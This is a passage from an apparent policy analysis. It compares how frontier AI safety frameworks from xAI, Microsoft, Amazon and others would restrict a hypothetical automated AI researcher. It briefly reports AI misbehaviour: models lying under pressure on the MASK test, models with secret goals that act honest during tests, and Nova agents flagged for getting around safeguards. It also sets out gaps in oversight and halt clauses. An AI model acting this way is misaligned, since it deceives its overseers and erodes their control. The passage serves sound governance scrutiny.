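The August version applied to xAI's existing models as well as future ones. In it, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

MASK first asks the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again in a setting that encourages a lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. MASK counts the model's answer as a lie if it differs from the one the model gave when asked neutrally.

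The limit was very lenient. Evasions and refusals do not count as lies, so a model could pass without giving any honest answers if it lied in 49% of tests and evaded the question in the other 51%.

A stricter limit would not have helped with automated research, because both criteria measure how a model responds to certain requests, not what it can do. If M refuses every question about weapons and never lies on MASK, it passes. It would still pass, with the same scores, if it improved until it could replace the whole research staff. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds have faults, but they at least depend on a model's ability to do research.

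xAI also left "system deployment" undefined and deleted the draft's reference to internal deployment. Staff could presumably use a model that failed both tests.

xAI did not apply the MASK limit strictly to releases either. A week after publishing the August version, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In the model card, xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. The criterion has no exception for coding models, although xAI did reserve the right to release a model when the expected benefits outweighed the risks on a particular benchmark. For internal use, the argument points the wrong way, since a model that writes code is much more likely to end up working on its successor than one that chats.

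### One sentence about internal rollout

On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a new version of its framework, which it said complied with California's SB 53. It added a sentence to the passage on deployment decisions: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." Oversight evasion means that a model gets around the people or systems monitoring it.

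This addition fixed two problems by covering staff explicitly and requiring xAI to look for a danger that matters in automated research. But xAI promised only to review the risk and did not say what result would delay a rollout. In the draft, it had at least intended to have safeguards in place first.

The word "extensive" leaves another gap. Giving every employee a chatbot would clearly be an extensive rollout, but xAI could treat a dozen researchers' use of M as a small trial and skip the review, no matter how many copies they ran.

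Grok 4.5 shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such a promise. In late June 2026, while the December version was still in force, Musk announced that the model had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, so SpaceX employees were arguably internal users, but Tesla is a separate company. xAI may have reviewed the model for oversight evasion before the test began, but it had not promised to publish any such review. The public launch followed on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

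### The plan to count Grok's code

xAI's plan to measure how much of its own code its models write dates from the beginning. An early copy of the February 2025 draft from xAI already contains it. The company would assess the percentage of code, or of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), that Grok generated, "or other potential metrics related to AI research and development automation". xAI kept the plan in August and December with almost the same wording, then dropped it in June 2026.

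This was never a strong commitment, since xAI only listed it among information it "may publish" and set no figure that would trigger a response. The share of code written by a model is also a crude measure of automated research. A model could write 90% of a company's code while people chose every experiment, or write only 10% but include the only important change to a training method.

Even so, this was the only item in any of the four versions that dealt directly with research automation. If the share had risen from 20% to 80% in six months, outsiders would have had good reason to ask what the models were working on and who was checking the work. OpenAI's figure for how much work its agents do is useful in a similar way. A company can produce such a figure with little effort from records it already keeps.

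### "Acceptable" risk in June 2026

The version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It no longer contains the two numerical criteria or the sentence on internal rollout. Instead, xAI promises to develop, market or use a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable. This wording follows the EU Code of Practice.

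On paper, this is a much broader promise. Before June, xAI had no rule that could stop it from training a model. Now it has one that covers training, release and use. The rule doesn't exempt small rollouts from "use", and the decision rule no longer exempts models whose benefits outweigh their risks. OpenAI's halt at Critical, by comparison, covers only "further development".

The promise lacks a standard. xAI refers to thresholds and to "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, but sets out neither. It compares a model with these tiers, adds a safety margin and reaches "an overall judgment". The omission is more puzzling because SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 describes the framework as defining capability thresholds and reports that the model scored below them. The company may have the numbers in an internal document, but outsiders cannot use them to check its decisions.

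The surrounding text also gives little sign that xAI had its own staff in mind. xAI lists three measures it may take to keep risks acceptable. Two limit which features different customers can use, and the third is to repeat the risk assessment. xAI requires evaluations before public release and promises to carry them out before "wider deployment", which suggests that some narrower use can come first. It also mentions a new evaluation if integrating a model into its systems materially increases risk, which could cover an automated researcher. Giving M access to the training clusters would surely qualify, but xAI says only that it "may" conduct this evaluation.

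xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. That is slow for a company that launched Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within 75 days of one another, although each public release should also have its own evaluations.

The June promise is therefore broader than what it replaced but harder to hold xAI to. A reader of the December version could ask whether xAI had looked for oversight evasion before a particular rollout. Under the June version, the reader can only ask whether xAI considered the risk acceptable, and the answer will always be yes if the rollout went ahead. The change makes little practical difference for automated research, since the old criteria would never have stopped it. Keeping the December sentence alongside the new promise would have been better than either alone.

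### What xAI did about its critics' complaints

A few weeks after the August version came out, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce risk very little. The main complaint was that a good score on MASK would not distinguish a safe model from one with secret goals that behaved honestly during tests so that people would trust and deploy it. MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own. This objection is convincing and would apply to any honesty benchmark that a company used as its only test for loss of control.

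xAI has since stopped using MASK as a pass mark. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 treats the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The company also changed the grading so that obvious role-play, such as the zoo example, no longer counts as lying. On the revised test, Grok 4.5 was dishonest 0.67% of the time and Grok 4.6 1.9%. Both figures are low, but the rate nearly tripled between two models released five weeks apart, and xAI has no published limit at which a rise like this would matter.

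In June, xAI added simulated deployments in sandboxes and post-release monitoring to its methods for assessing loss of control. These are better suited than an honesty test to finding a misbehaving agent, but they still need a standard for what counts as failure.

AI Lab Watch also objected that xAI had not specified whether "deployment" included internal deployment. The December sentence partly addressed this objection, and the June promise addresses it if "use" includes use by xAI's staff.

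A third complaint concerned security. In August, xAI had claimed without giving evidence that its protections would stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. AI Lab Watch found this implausible, partly because Musk said soon afterwards that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. In December, xAI listed specific measures, such as encrypting the weights. In June, it named the security standards it follows and added insiders and state-sponsored attackers to the threats it plans for. That is an improvement, though a list of standards does not show how well the protections work.

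Two of the critique's points look worse for xAI now than they did in 2025. AI Lab Watch complained that the August version lacked the draft's thresholds. The complaint was a little harsh, because the draft's numbers were only examples and the August version had two criteria of its own, but it fairly describes the June version. xAI has also removed the plan to assess internal AI use, which AI Lab Watch had singled out as better than nothing.

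### Why "may" matters in the shutdown clause

All four versions include an emergency provision. In February 2025, xAI wrote that if letting a system run would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, it "would temporarily fully shut down" the system. Since August 2025, it has written that it "may" do so. The change made shutdown an option rather than the expected response, although xAI had already qualified the earlier version by introducing its list of emergency steps with the word "potentially".

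In June 2026 xAI widened the provision's trigger from a catastrophic event to any "risk". The company can now invoke the provision in more situations but is never required to.

Even with "would", this provision could not replace a halt clause, because it applies to a system that is already running, after xAI has learned of a threat, and the shutdown lasts only until the company has "a more targeted response". It would fit well if xAI caught M hiding flaws in its successor, N, but not if M did excellent, honest work at ten times the usual speed, since there would be no incident to respond to.

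### Research ability as a selling point

xAI does now test whether its models can automate AI research, though not because its framework requires it. When the company assessed dangerous capabilities for xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, it covered weapons, hacking and manipulation. The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 each have a section on "R&D enablement", which measures how well the model can automate parts of training and evaluating "new versions of itself".

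The main test consists of 29 tasks typical of the work of the company's engineers, such as debugging training infrastructure and working out whether a model in training has learned to cheat. Grok 4.3 scored 40.6%, Grok 4.5 scored 57.1% and Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%, excluding two tasks it refused.

The company also let an unfinished version of Grok 4.6 try to speed up the system that runs it. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes to the code. Three are now in production, and together they made Grok about 3% faster at reading prompts and 1.5% faster at writing replies. The gains are small, but they came from a model changing the company's production code before its own release, with people deciding which changes to keep. Grok 4.5 had also generated some of the examples used to train Grok 4.6.

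SpaceXAI presents these results as evidence that its models are useful and expects progress in this area to improve their other abilities. Neither card links the results to a safety threshold. OpenAI and Meta use similar tests to decide whether a model needs more safeguards. xAI could easily do the same, because it has already done the hard part of building a realistic test from its engineers' daily work. For example, it could require a review for oversight evasion before any model that scored above 70% could work on training code.

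### No later version under the SpaceX name

xAI has changed its name since it last changed its framework. It began trading as SpaceXAI in July 2026, after SpaceX acquired it (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), though the legal entity is still XAI LLC. In October, Musk announced that the company would be renamed again, to SpaceXSI, but did not set a date (Constantin, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, 2026).

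The model card for Grok 4.6, published in August, cites the June framework as the one in force. Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September with stronger protections against requests for help with dangerous biology and hacking. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes these protections but does not mention a new framework. No later version of the framework appears to have come out under any of the company's names by early December.

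### Model M under xAI's rules

Suppose M is an xAI model that refuses to help with weapons and scores well on honesty tests. The table treats the February draft as if it had applied to M.

| Version | Releasing M | Training M further | Staff using M for research | Using M to build N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | Allowed with adequate safeguards | Allowed | Allowed; broad use needs adequate safeguards | Allowed; broad use needs adequate safeguards |
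| August 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| December 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed; review before "extensive rollout" | Allowed; review before "extensive rollout" |
| June 2026 | Allowed if xAI finds the risk acceptable | Allowed if xAI finds the risk acceptable | Allowed if xAI finds the risk acceptable | Allowed if xAI finds the risk acceptable |

Under the June version, the outcome depends on whether xAI counts rapid self-improvement as a systemic risk. Rapid self-improvement is not one of the four main risks. The closest is loss of control, which xAI defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If M followed instructions and could be switched off, there would be no loss of control under that definition, however quickly M produced N. But xAI may also assess risks outside the four, so it could decide that the pace was unacceptable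 and stop M's work.

If xAI assessed M's effect on the pace of research, it would have to set its own limit, with no published figure to start from. Its researchers could make a strong case for a generous one, because the company already treats a model's ability to improve its successors as a reason to build it.

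## Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon both signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks in February 2025. Unlike xAI, both name automated AI research as a danger and set a threshold for it. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment of a model it cannot make safe, while Amazon promises only not to deploy such a model. Neither sets any condition on its own staff's use of its models.

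### Where AI research falls in Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which is unrelated to the OpenAI document of the same name, originally tracked three kinds of capability: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and "advanced autonomy". Microsoft defines advanced autonomy as the ability to "complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research and development". It rates each model at one of four levels.

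| Autonomy level | What the model can do | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour | Microsoft's usual requirements |
| Medium | Software tasks worth a few hours of human work, with help when something complicated goes wrong | Microsoft's usual requirements |
| High | General tasks worth several days of human work, including recovery from complex errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level | Further review and mitigations |
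| Critical | The whole of AI research and development, at a fraction of the labour cost and with a major acceleration | Further review and mitigations |

Only the Critical level mentions AI research, but an automated researcher would probably reach High first, because so much of AI research is coding. In early 2026, METR measured a time horizon of 14 hours, or nearly two working days, for a leading model, so the best models may already have been close to High. Microsoft therefore has to review a model well before the model can replace the research staff.

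After applying mitigations, Microsoft tests the model again to make sure that its capabilities are "rated low or medium". This step works better for weapons than for autonomy. A model that reliably refuses to help is less useful to an attacker, but monitoring an automated researcher does not reduce its ability to do research, so Microsoft would have to make it worse at research to bring its rating down to medium.

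Microsoft probably would not apply the rule so literally. It also writes that mitigations should keep a model's "risk level" at low or medium, and it considers the safeguards around a model and how much the model adds to existing tools. It could argue that a model doing research under close monitoring is a medium risk, or that the model adds little to what open-weight models can do. The second argument is as weak when applied to self-improvement as OpenAI's marginal-risk clause.

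### When Microsoft would pause

Microsoft's halt clause is a single sentence in the part on mitigations. If the company identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". The clause covers both activities, as the Seoul commitments do, and applies to any risk that Microsoft identifies while carrying out the framework, whatever the model's level. It is also harder to satisfy on paper alone than OpenAI's equivalent, because OpenAI can end its halt by specifying adequate safeguards, but Microsoft must wait until a method exists that can deal with the risk.

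However, the pause begins when Microsoft concludes that it cannot mitigate the risk, not when a model reaches Critical. Until then, the framework restricts only deployment, and engineers can keep training the model while they look for a mitigation. They will usually have another idea to try, so months could pass before Microsoft declares the risk unmanageable.

Microsoft never defines "deployment", and the evidence on whether it includes staff use is mixed. The company refers to models "being developed, used, and deployed by Microsoft", which suggests that use and deployment are different. Most of its deployment safeguards, such as documentation for customers and early access for trusted users before general availability, also concern outsiders. However, it promises to share test results with teams inside Microsoft as well as with external deployers. On balance, "deployment" seems to mean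 mainly release, so a pause in deployment might leave staff free to use the model.

The word "development" could partly fill this gap if it covered building a successor with the dangerous model's help. But Microsoft, like OpenAI, doesn't specify what it would stop developing, so it could pause work on one model and continue with the next.

Microsoft's security rules do not restrict research use either. For a model rated High, Microsoft limits access to the weights, with exceptions for "core research" and for safety and security teams. Core researchers are the people most likely to want a model to do research work. For Critical models, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. These measures would make theft harder without slowing authorised work.

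### What Microsoft changed in February 2026

Microsoft appears to have revised its framework only once, in February 2026. It kept the halt clause and the autonomy levels word for word. The changes that matter for internal use affect which models Microsoft tests and when it tests them.

The first version of Microsoft's framework covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. The second covers models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Outsiders can check this definition more easily, but Microsoft no longer includes a model simply because it is optimising the model for frontier capabilities.

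The revision also covers models that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes, including other companies' models. Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. If Microsoft's researchers automated their work with another developer's model and did little or no fine-tuning, the framework would not require them to assess that model. This is a significant omission, because a model can speed up Microsoft's research no matter who trained it.

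Microsoft screens the models its framework covers with benchmarks for six general abilities, including software engineering and autonomy. It already did so during and after pretraining and before deployment, and in 2026 it added a round after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a finished one. The new round is useful because post-training can greatly improve a model's ability to act as an agent. The screening could reveal that a model is good at research before staff start using it, although Microsoft does not require them to wait for the result.

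A model that shows frontier capabilities in the screening gets a deeper assessment, which determines its level. Microsoft used to promise to repeat this assessment at least every six months, but now repeats it only after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile". The lighter screening still takes place every six months, so Microsoft should notice if better tools make a model much more capable. But if Microsoft does not count staff use as deployment, giving an internal model access to the training code might not trigger a new assessment.

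Microsoft also added loss of control to its tracked capabilities. Its definition includes "self-reinforcing mechanisms", which might cover some forms of self-improvement. The company has not yet set levels for this capability and is still studying how to test for it. In the same revision, it dropped a reference to automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, one of the few safeguards in the first version that would have suited an automated researcher. Microsoft may still do this monitoring.

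### Amazon's higher threshold

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets one threshold for each of three risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. A model reaches the AI research threshold when it could replace human researchers and automate every step, from research to deployment, of producing frontier models that "will pose severe risk". Amazon's examples of such risk are faster development of enhanced weapons and of new methods for attacking computer systems.

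This is a very high threshold, and Amazon has no lower one to give early warning. Suppose a model does 90% of the work of developing a new model, measured by the time it takes people, and finishes almost instantly. If people do the other 10% at their usual speed, development could be up to ten times as fast. In practice it would speed up less, because experiments take time and computing power. The acceleration would still be enormous, but it would not reach Amazon's threshold because people would still be doing some of the research.

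The reference to models that "will pose severe risk" narrows the threshold further. Amazon could argue that a system that automates work on shopping assistants does not qualify. The argument would be weaker if the system worked on a general-purpose frontier model, which might learn about weapons or hacking regardless of its intended use.

### What Amazon must do before release

In the overview of its framework, Amazon promises that a model at the threshold "will not be publicly deployed without appropriate risk mitigation measures". Elsewhere it omits the word "publicly" from this promise, but its rules for launch decisions also concern public release, so the commitment is best read as a condition on release. Amazon never promises to stop training a dangerous model, although it cites the Seoul commitments, which also cover development, as the basis for its framework.

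Amazon accepts some duties before release. It evaluates frontier models during training as well as before deployment, so it could learn early that a model had crossed a threshold. If it does, it must introduce security measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights and to the controls that restrict the model. These duties depend on what the model can do, so they would apply even if Amazon planned to keep the model inside the company.

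Amazon's security measures do not restrict employees who have permission to use the model. Its other protections, called safety measures, are meant to prevent people from drawing out the dangerous capability "following deployment". So Amazon could meet its security requirements and still let an automated researcher work on the next model.

The most relevant protection is a two-person rule for every change engineers make to Amazon's code, described in an appendix on the company's general security practices. If a model wrote the training code for its successor, a person would presumably have to approve it. This could catch some sabotage, but Amazon describes the rule as existing practice and does not tie it to the research threshold. Amazon also does not say whether an AI agent could count as one of the two people. Even a human reviewer might struggle to check thousands of changes a day.

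### A research danger with a release condition

Amazon's remedy addresses one version of the danger it describes. The company's example of an adequate safeguard is "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors", which suggests a customer who uses an Amazon model to develop a second model for designing weapons. Amazon has good reason to worry about such customers because it sells computing power as well as access to models, and controls at release would help to stop them.

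But Amazon introduces the threshold with a broader concern that automated research could speed up the development of more dangerous models. Amazon's own laboratories could speed up that development without any malicious customer being involved. The acceleration would begin when staff started using the model, and the promised safeguards might not apply until months later.

Microsoft comes closer than Amazon to addressing this problem, but only because its framework has a clause on pausing development. Its table of autonomy levels sets requirements only for deployment, even at the Critical level. Without the pause clause, Microsoft would also have named automated research as a danger but set a condition only on release.

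Amazon does not appear to have revised its framework by early December 2026, although it promised to revisit it at least once a year. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it again promised safeguards "before deploying any model that reaches these thresholds". In September 2026 an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that companies should release models when they are "ready and safe", but did not call for a slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Two months later Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake", as Moore (2026) reported in *'Get the foundation right'*. These statements are consistent with a framework that restricts the release of models but not their training.

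### Who makes the decision

The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model. They receive its ratings before and after mitigation, along with a written case that the risk is now low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft does not name the officers' positions or specify who would order a pause in development. The latter omission is strange because the pause is the strongest promise Microsoft makes. The board and internal auditors oversee the process, and the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework.

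At Amazon, evaluators report any model that exceeds a threshold to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed it. Senior leaders then approve the mitigations and make a "go/no-go decision" before launch. Reporting to the Chief Security Officer gives someone outside the development team a chance to object. But the framework gives the board no role, and Amazon does not require its leaders to decide whether employees may use the model before launch.

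### How Amazon assessed its Nova models

Amazon has published detailed assessments of two of its Nova models and found both below all three thresholds. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) tested Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model, on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a model with a deliberately damaged table of word representations. It worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages, but then submitted a version that crashed during scoring.

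METR reviewed transcripts of six tasks and found every solution either broken or much worse than the reference solutions. It concluded that Premier could not yet run a fully automated research programme. Amazon was evidently right that the model was far below a threshold that a model reaches only if it can replace human researchers.

A second test was more worrying. Amazon had groups of agents cooperate or compete on research goals in 100 simulated scenarios, and AI judges looked for unsafe behaviour such as getting around safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2% of Premier agents, compared with 17.4% of agents using the earlier Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the results and decided that none of this behaviour crossed a critical threshold. This is unsurprising, because the threshold is based on whether a model can replace researchers and sets no limit on misconduct, but a model that was good at research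 and often broke the rules would be a poor choice for building a successor.

METR also noted that content filters were active during these trials and recommended repeating some of the trials with the safeguards off, in case the filters had hidden what the model could do. Such repeat trials matter especially for internal use, where researchers may have a helpful-only version of the model. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of a model's abilities.

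*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite also failed the repair task, by copying in weights of the wrong dimensions. In another task, it tried several designs for a language model but did not train any of them. It found a valid way to speed up a training script, but only by trial and error. The report contains no results from the multi-agent simulation, so it is unclear whether the rate of flagged behaviour rose or fell. In both assessments, Amazon describes the RE-Bench results in words and gives no scores, which makes it hard to see how quickly its models are approaching the threshold.

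METR again agreed with Amazon's conclusion, mainly because of test results that Amazon had given it. Amazon also gave METR enough information to put an upper limit on the delay between the model's internal use and its public deployment. METR wrote that this, together with evidence that the tests had not badly understated the model's ability, made it more confident in the assessment. The longer the delay, the less an evaluation at launch can reveal about the risks inside the company. Amazon's framework does not require information about the delay, and the published assessment does not give its length. Including it in every assessment would be an easy improvement.

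Amazon has also acted on a risk that fell below its threshold. In a study of Nova 2.0 Lite with almost 800 participants, outside testers found that the model gave meaningful help with planning radiological attacks, though not enough to cross Amazon's weapons threshold. Amazon still strengthened its filters and monitoring. It could do the same for automated research, for example by requiring closer supervision once a model does half of the work of Amazon's researchers.

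Amazon promised to publish assessments of further Nova models as they became generally available, so this commitment, too, depends on release. It also covers a family that Amazon is largely abandoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon began retiring most of them, including Premier, in July 2026 to concentrate on a single frontier model.

On 1 December, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, which is probably that model. It is designed for software engineering and long tasks without human help, and anyone can download its weights. Ergo scored 20.5% on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, compared with 72.6% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so Ergo is unlikely to replace Amazon's research staff. But it outscored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the same test, so Amazon's models are much closer to automated research than they were when Premier was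 crashing on repair tasks.

Open weights also make Amazon's release condition harder to meet. People who run a model on their own hardware can leave out the company's content filters and retrain the model to remove its refusals. If a later version of Ergo reached one of the thresholds, Amazon would need safeguards that still worked after such changes, or it would have to keep the weights private.

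### How Microsoft assesses its own models

Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, minus some details it withholds for security or commercial reasons. It is harder to establish how the company has rated its own MAI models for autonomy. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes its work with government testing institutes in the United States and elsewhere, and an alliance with 18 universities that look for weaknesses in AI systems. *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), announces joint work with the company on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and test safeguards.

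These partnerships could make Microsoft's ratings more reliable, but they cannot replace the ratings. The most useful disclosure would be each MAI model's autonomy level, the date of the assessment, and the date employees began using the model. Outsiders could then tell whether Microsoft had rated a model High and whether its researchers were already relying on it by then.

### Model M at the two companies

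Model M can do most of the work of its developer's researchers. Microsoft would rate it High, or Critical if it could do all of that work cheaply and much faster. M would stay below Amazon's threshold until it could do all of the work. The table shows what each company could do with M before effective safeguards were in place.

| Company and situation | Releasing M | Training M further | Staff using M for research | Using M to build N |
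|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, still looking for mitigations | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed unless "deployment" includes staff use | Allowed unless "deployment" includes staff use |
| Microsoft, after deciding it cannot mitigate the risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden only if "deployment" includes staff use | Forbidden if "development" includes N or "deployment" includes staff use |
| Amazon, M does most of the research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
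| Amazon, M does all of the research | Forbidden | Allowed with security measures | Allowed with security measures | Allowed with security measures |

At Microsoft, the outcome would depend largely on how soon someone concluded that the available mitigations were inadequate. The company could spend months improving its monitoring of M while using M to develop N. If it finished N first, it would have to test N too, but it could use N to develop the next model on the same terms.

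Under Amazon's framework, a model could do 90% of the work of developing the next model without any special safeguards. If that next model then did all of the work of developing its own successor, Amazon would have to protect the model's weights and report the result to senior leaders. They could keep the model off the market indefinitely and still let it build its successor.

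## Magic, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Chinese developers

Magic, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42 and Naver have published frameworks, but only Magic has set a threshold for automated AI research. None of the five clearly promises to stop its own staff from using a dangerous model. METR listed no framework from a Chinese company in December 2025. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has tested models against a framework that covers automated research.

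| Developer | Latest known version | Self-improvement threshold | Promised halt | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 2024 | Yes | Development, if tests are not ready or "in the worst case" | Automated monitoring "may" apply |
| G42 | Early 2025 | No | Deployment if safeguards fall short, development if security does | Deployment safeguards cover external products only |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | None | Tight limits on access to unreleased weights |
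| NVIDIA | August 2025 | No | Development, "when necessary" | Only essential staff can access a frontier model's weights at first |
| Naver | July 2026 | No | None | No specific rule |

### Magic's coding-test trigger

Sequoia Capital, an investor in Magic, describes the start-up's goal as automating "AI research and code generation". Magic therefore had good reason to include automated research among the dangers in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy. The other dangers it lists are hacking, models that replicate on their own and, potentially, help with biological weapons.

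Magic had not yet trained a frontier model, so it put off most of the detailed work until one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems, updated regularly so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. Once a model passed 50%, Magic would add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before "substantial further model development" or public deployment. If the tests were not ready by then, Magic would "halt further model development" until they were.

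This halt depends on whether Magic is prepared, so nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. That is a strength because a company without good tests may never find the evidence that would trigger an ordinary halt clause. The wording also isn't limited to the model that passed 50%, so the halt would probably apply to work on a successor too.

However, contest problems are short and self-contained, so results on them are weak evidence of whether a model can run a research project. The trigger was also low, since leading models had passed 50% by early 2025. Once the tests exist, the halt ends, and what happens next depends on the threshold for research.

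A model reaches that threshold if it brings about a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling" or can replace high-level machine-learning researchers. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so it doubles when a new technique halves the computing power needed to train an equally good model. The first condition covers a model that greatly speeds up people's work without replacing them. Amazon's threshold would not cover such a model. The second condition, unlike OpenAI's leading indicator, doesn't require superhuman ability. However, Magic called its capability levels illustrative, and METR's excerpts give no figure for "dramatic".

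If a model crosses a red line, Magic's possible responses include "delaying or pausing development in the worst case" until it has mitigated or contained the dangerous capability. The word "contained" is a potential loophole, because Magic could argue that keeping an automated researcher inside the company contains it.

Magic requires deployment safeguards, such as a classifier that checks the model's outputs, before it makes a dangerous model available for "wide use". It adds that "automated detection may also apply for internal usage". Mentioning internal use was unusual for a company in 2024, but Magic made this monitoring optional and designed it to catch misuse. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks isn't designed to stop an employee from asking model M, the hypothetical automated researcher, to improve a training method for its successor, N.

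In December 2025, METR still counted Magic's policy among the existing ones. In the text METR quoted, the full tests and safeguards were still to come. Either no Magic model had passed 50% by then, or Magic had not updated its policy as promised. It is unclear whether the policy is still in force a year later.

### G42's two kinds of halt

According to METR, the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, covers biological threats and hacking, which G42 calls an initial list. The company sets four levels of deployment safeguards and four levels of security, matched to a model's capabilities.

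G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't achieve the deployment safeguards the model needs, and must pause "further capabilities development of the model" if it can't achieve the necessary security. This is clearer than what OpenAI or Microsoft say about what would stop, but the pause would cover only that model's development. Staff could still use the model to build a new one from scratch. G42's deployment safeguards would not prevent this, because they apply only to products "deployed externally".

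G42 also lets a model skip in-depth testing if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have already judged to be below the threshold. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work. The exemption can't be used for automated research, because G42 has no threshold for it.

### Naver's three months and sixfold growth

Naver announced its first framework on 17 June 2024, according to Eastern Mirror's *Naver unveils AI safety framework to respond to possible risks* (2024). In the English version, dated 7 August, Naver (2024) named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks, and defined loss of control as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species".

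Naver planned to evaluate its frontier systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. It did not define a sixfold increase, but suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator.

Naver's quarterly evaluation would almost always come before a sixfold increase in computing. If Naver quadrupled its computing every year, a sixfold increase would take more than 15 months. The growth rule would bring an evaluation forward only if computing rose sixfold in under three months, a rate of nearly 1,300-fold a year. Automated research is one of the few things that might cause such growth, but automated researchers could achieve much of their progress through better methods on the same chips, which an indicator based on computing would not measure.

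Naver promised to withhold only deployment, and it did not specify what test result would count as a sign of lost control. It planned to offer some special-purpose systems only to authorised users. A company's researchers are already authorised users, so this restriction would barely affect M.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, drops the loss-of-control category and both evaluation triggers. Naver now assesses services for possible harm to users, other participants and the wider public, considering physical safety, economic value and unjust discrimination. The strictest category covers services in high-risk fields, as defined by South Korea's AI Basic Act, that could have a large impact. Naver assesses these before and after launch. It checks whether services meet its safety standards but does not explicitly promise to cancel or delay the launch of one that fails.

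Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports that Naver no longer considers it enough to make a single model safe when services used by tens of millions of people combine several models. That is a good reason for a search and shopping company to assess its services, but not to drop the checks on its models.

Naver might not treat M as a service. If it did, M would have few users and would not obviously belong to a high-risk field. Unless Naver expected M to have a large impact on people outside the company, M could fall into the lowest risk category, where most of Naver's response comes after launch.

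### How NVIDIA scores a product

NVIDIA's current framework has applied since August 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three ratings is its overall rating. A frontier model gets a 5, which requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

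NVIDIA can lower a 5 to a 4 by testing the model for a well-defined use and technically restricting it to that use. A business unit leader can then approve the model. This makes sense for a product such as a warehouse robot. But NVIDIA could also define M's use as research on its own computing cluster, with human oversight, and that restriction would reduce the scrutiny M receives.

In the detailed assessment, NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

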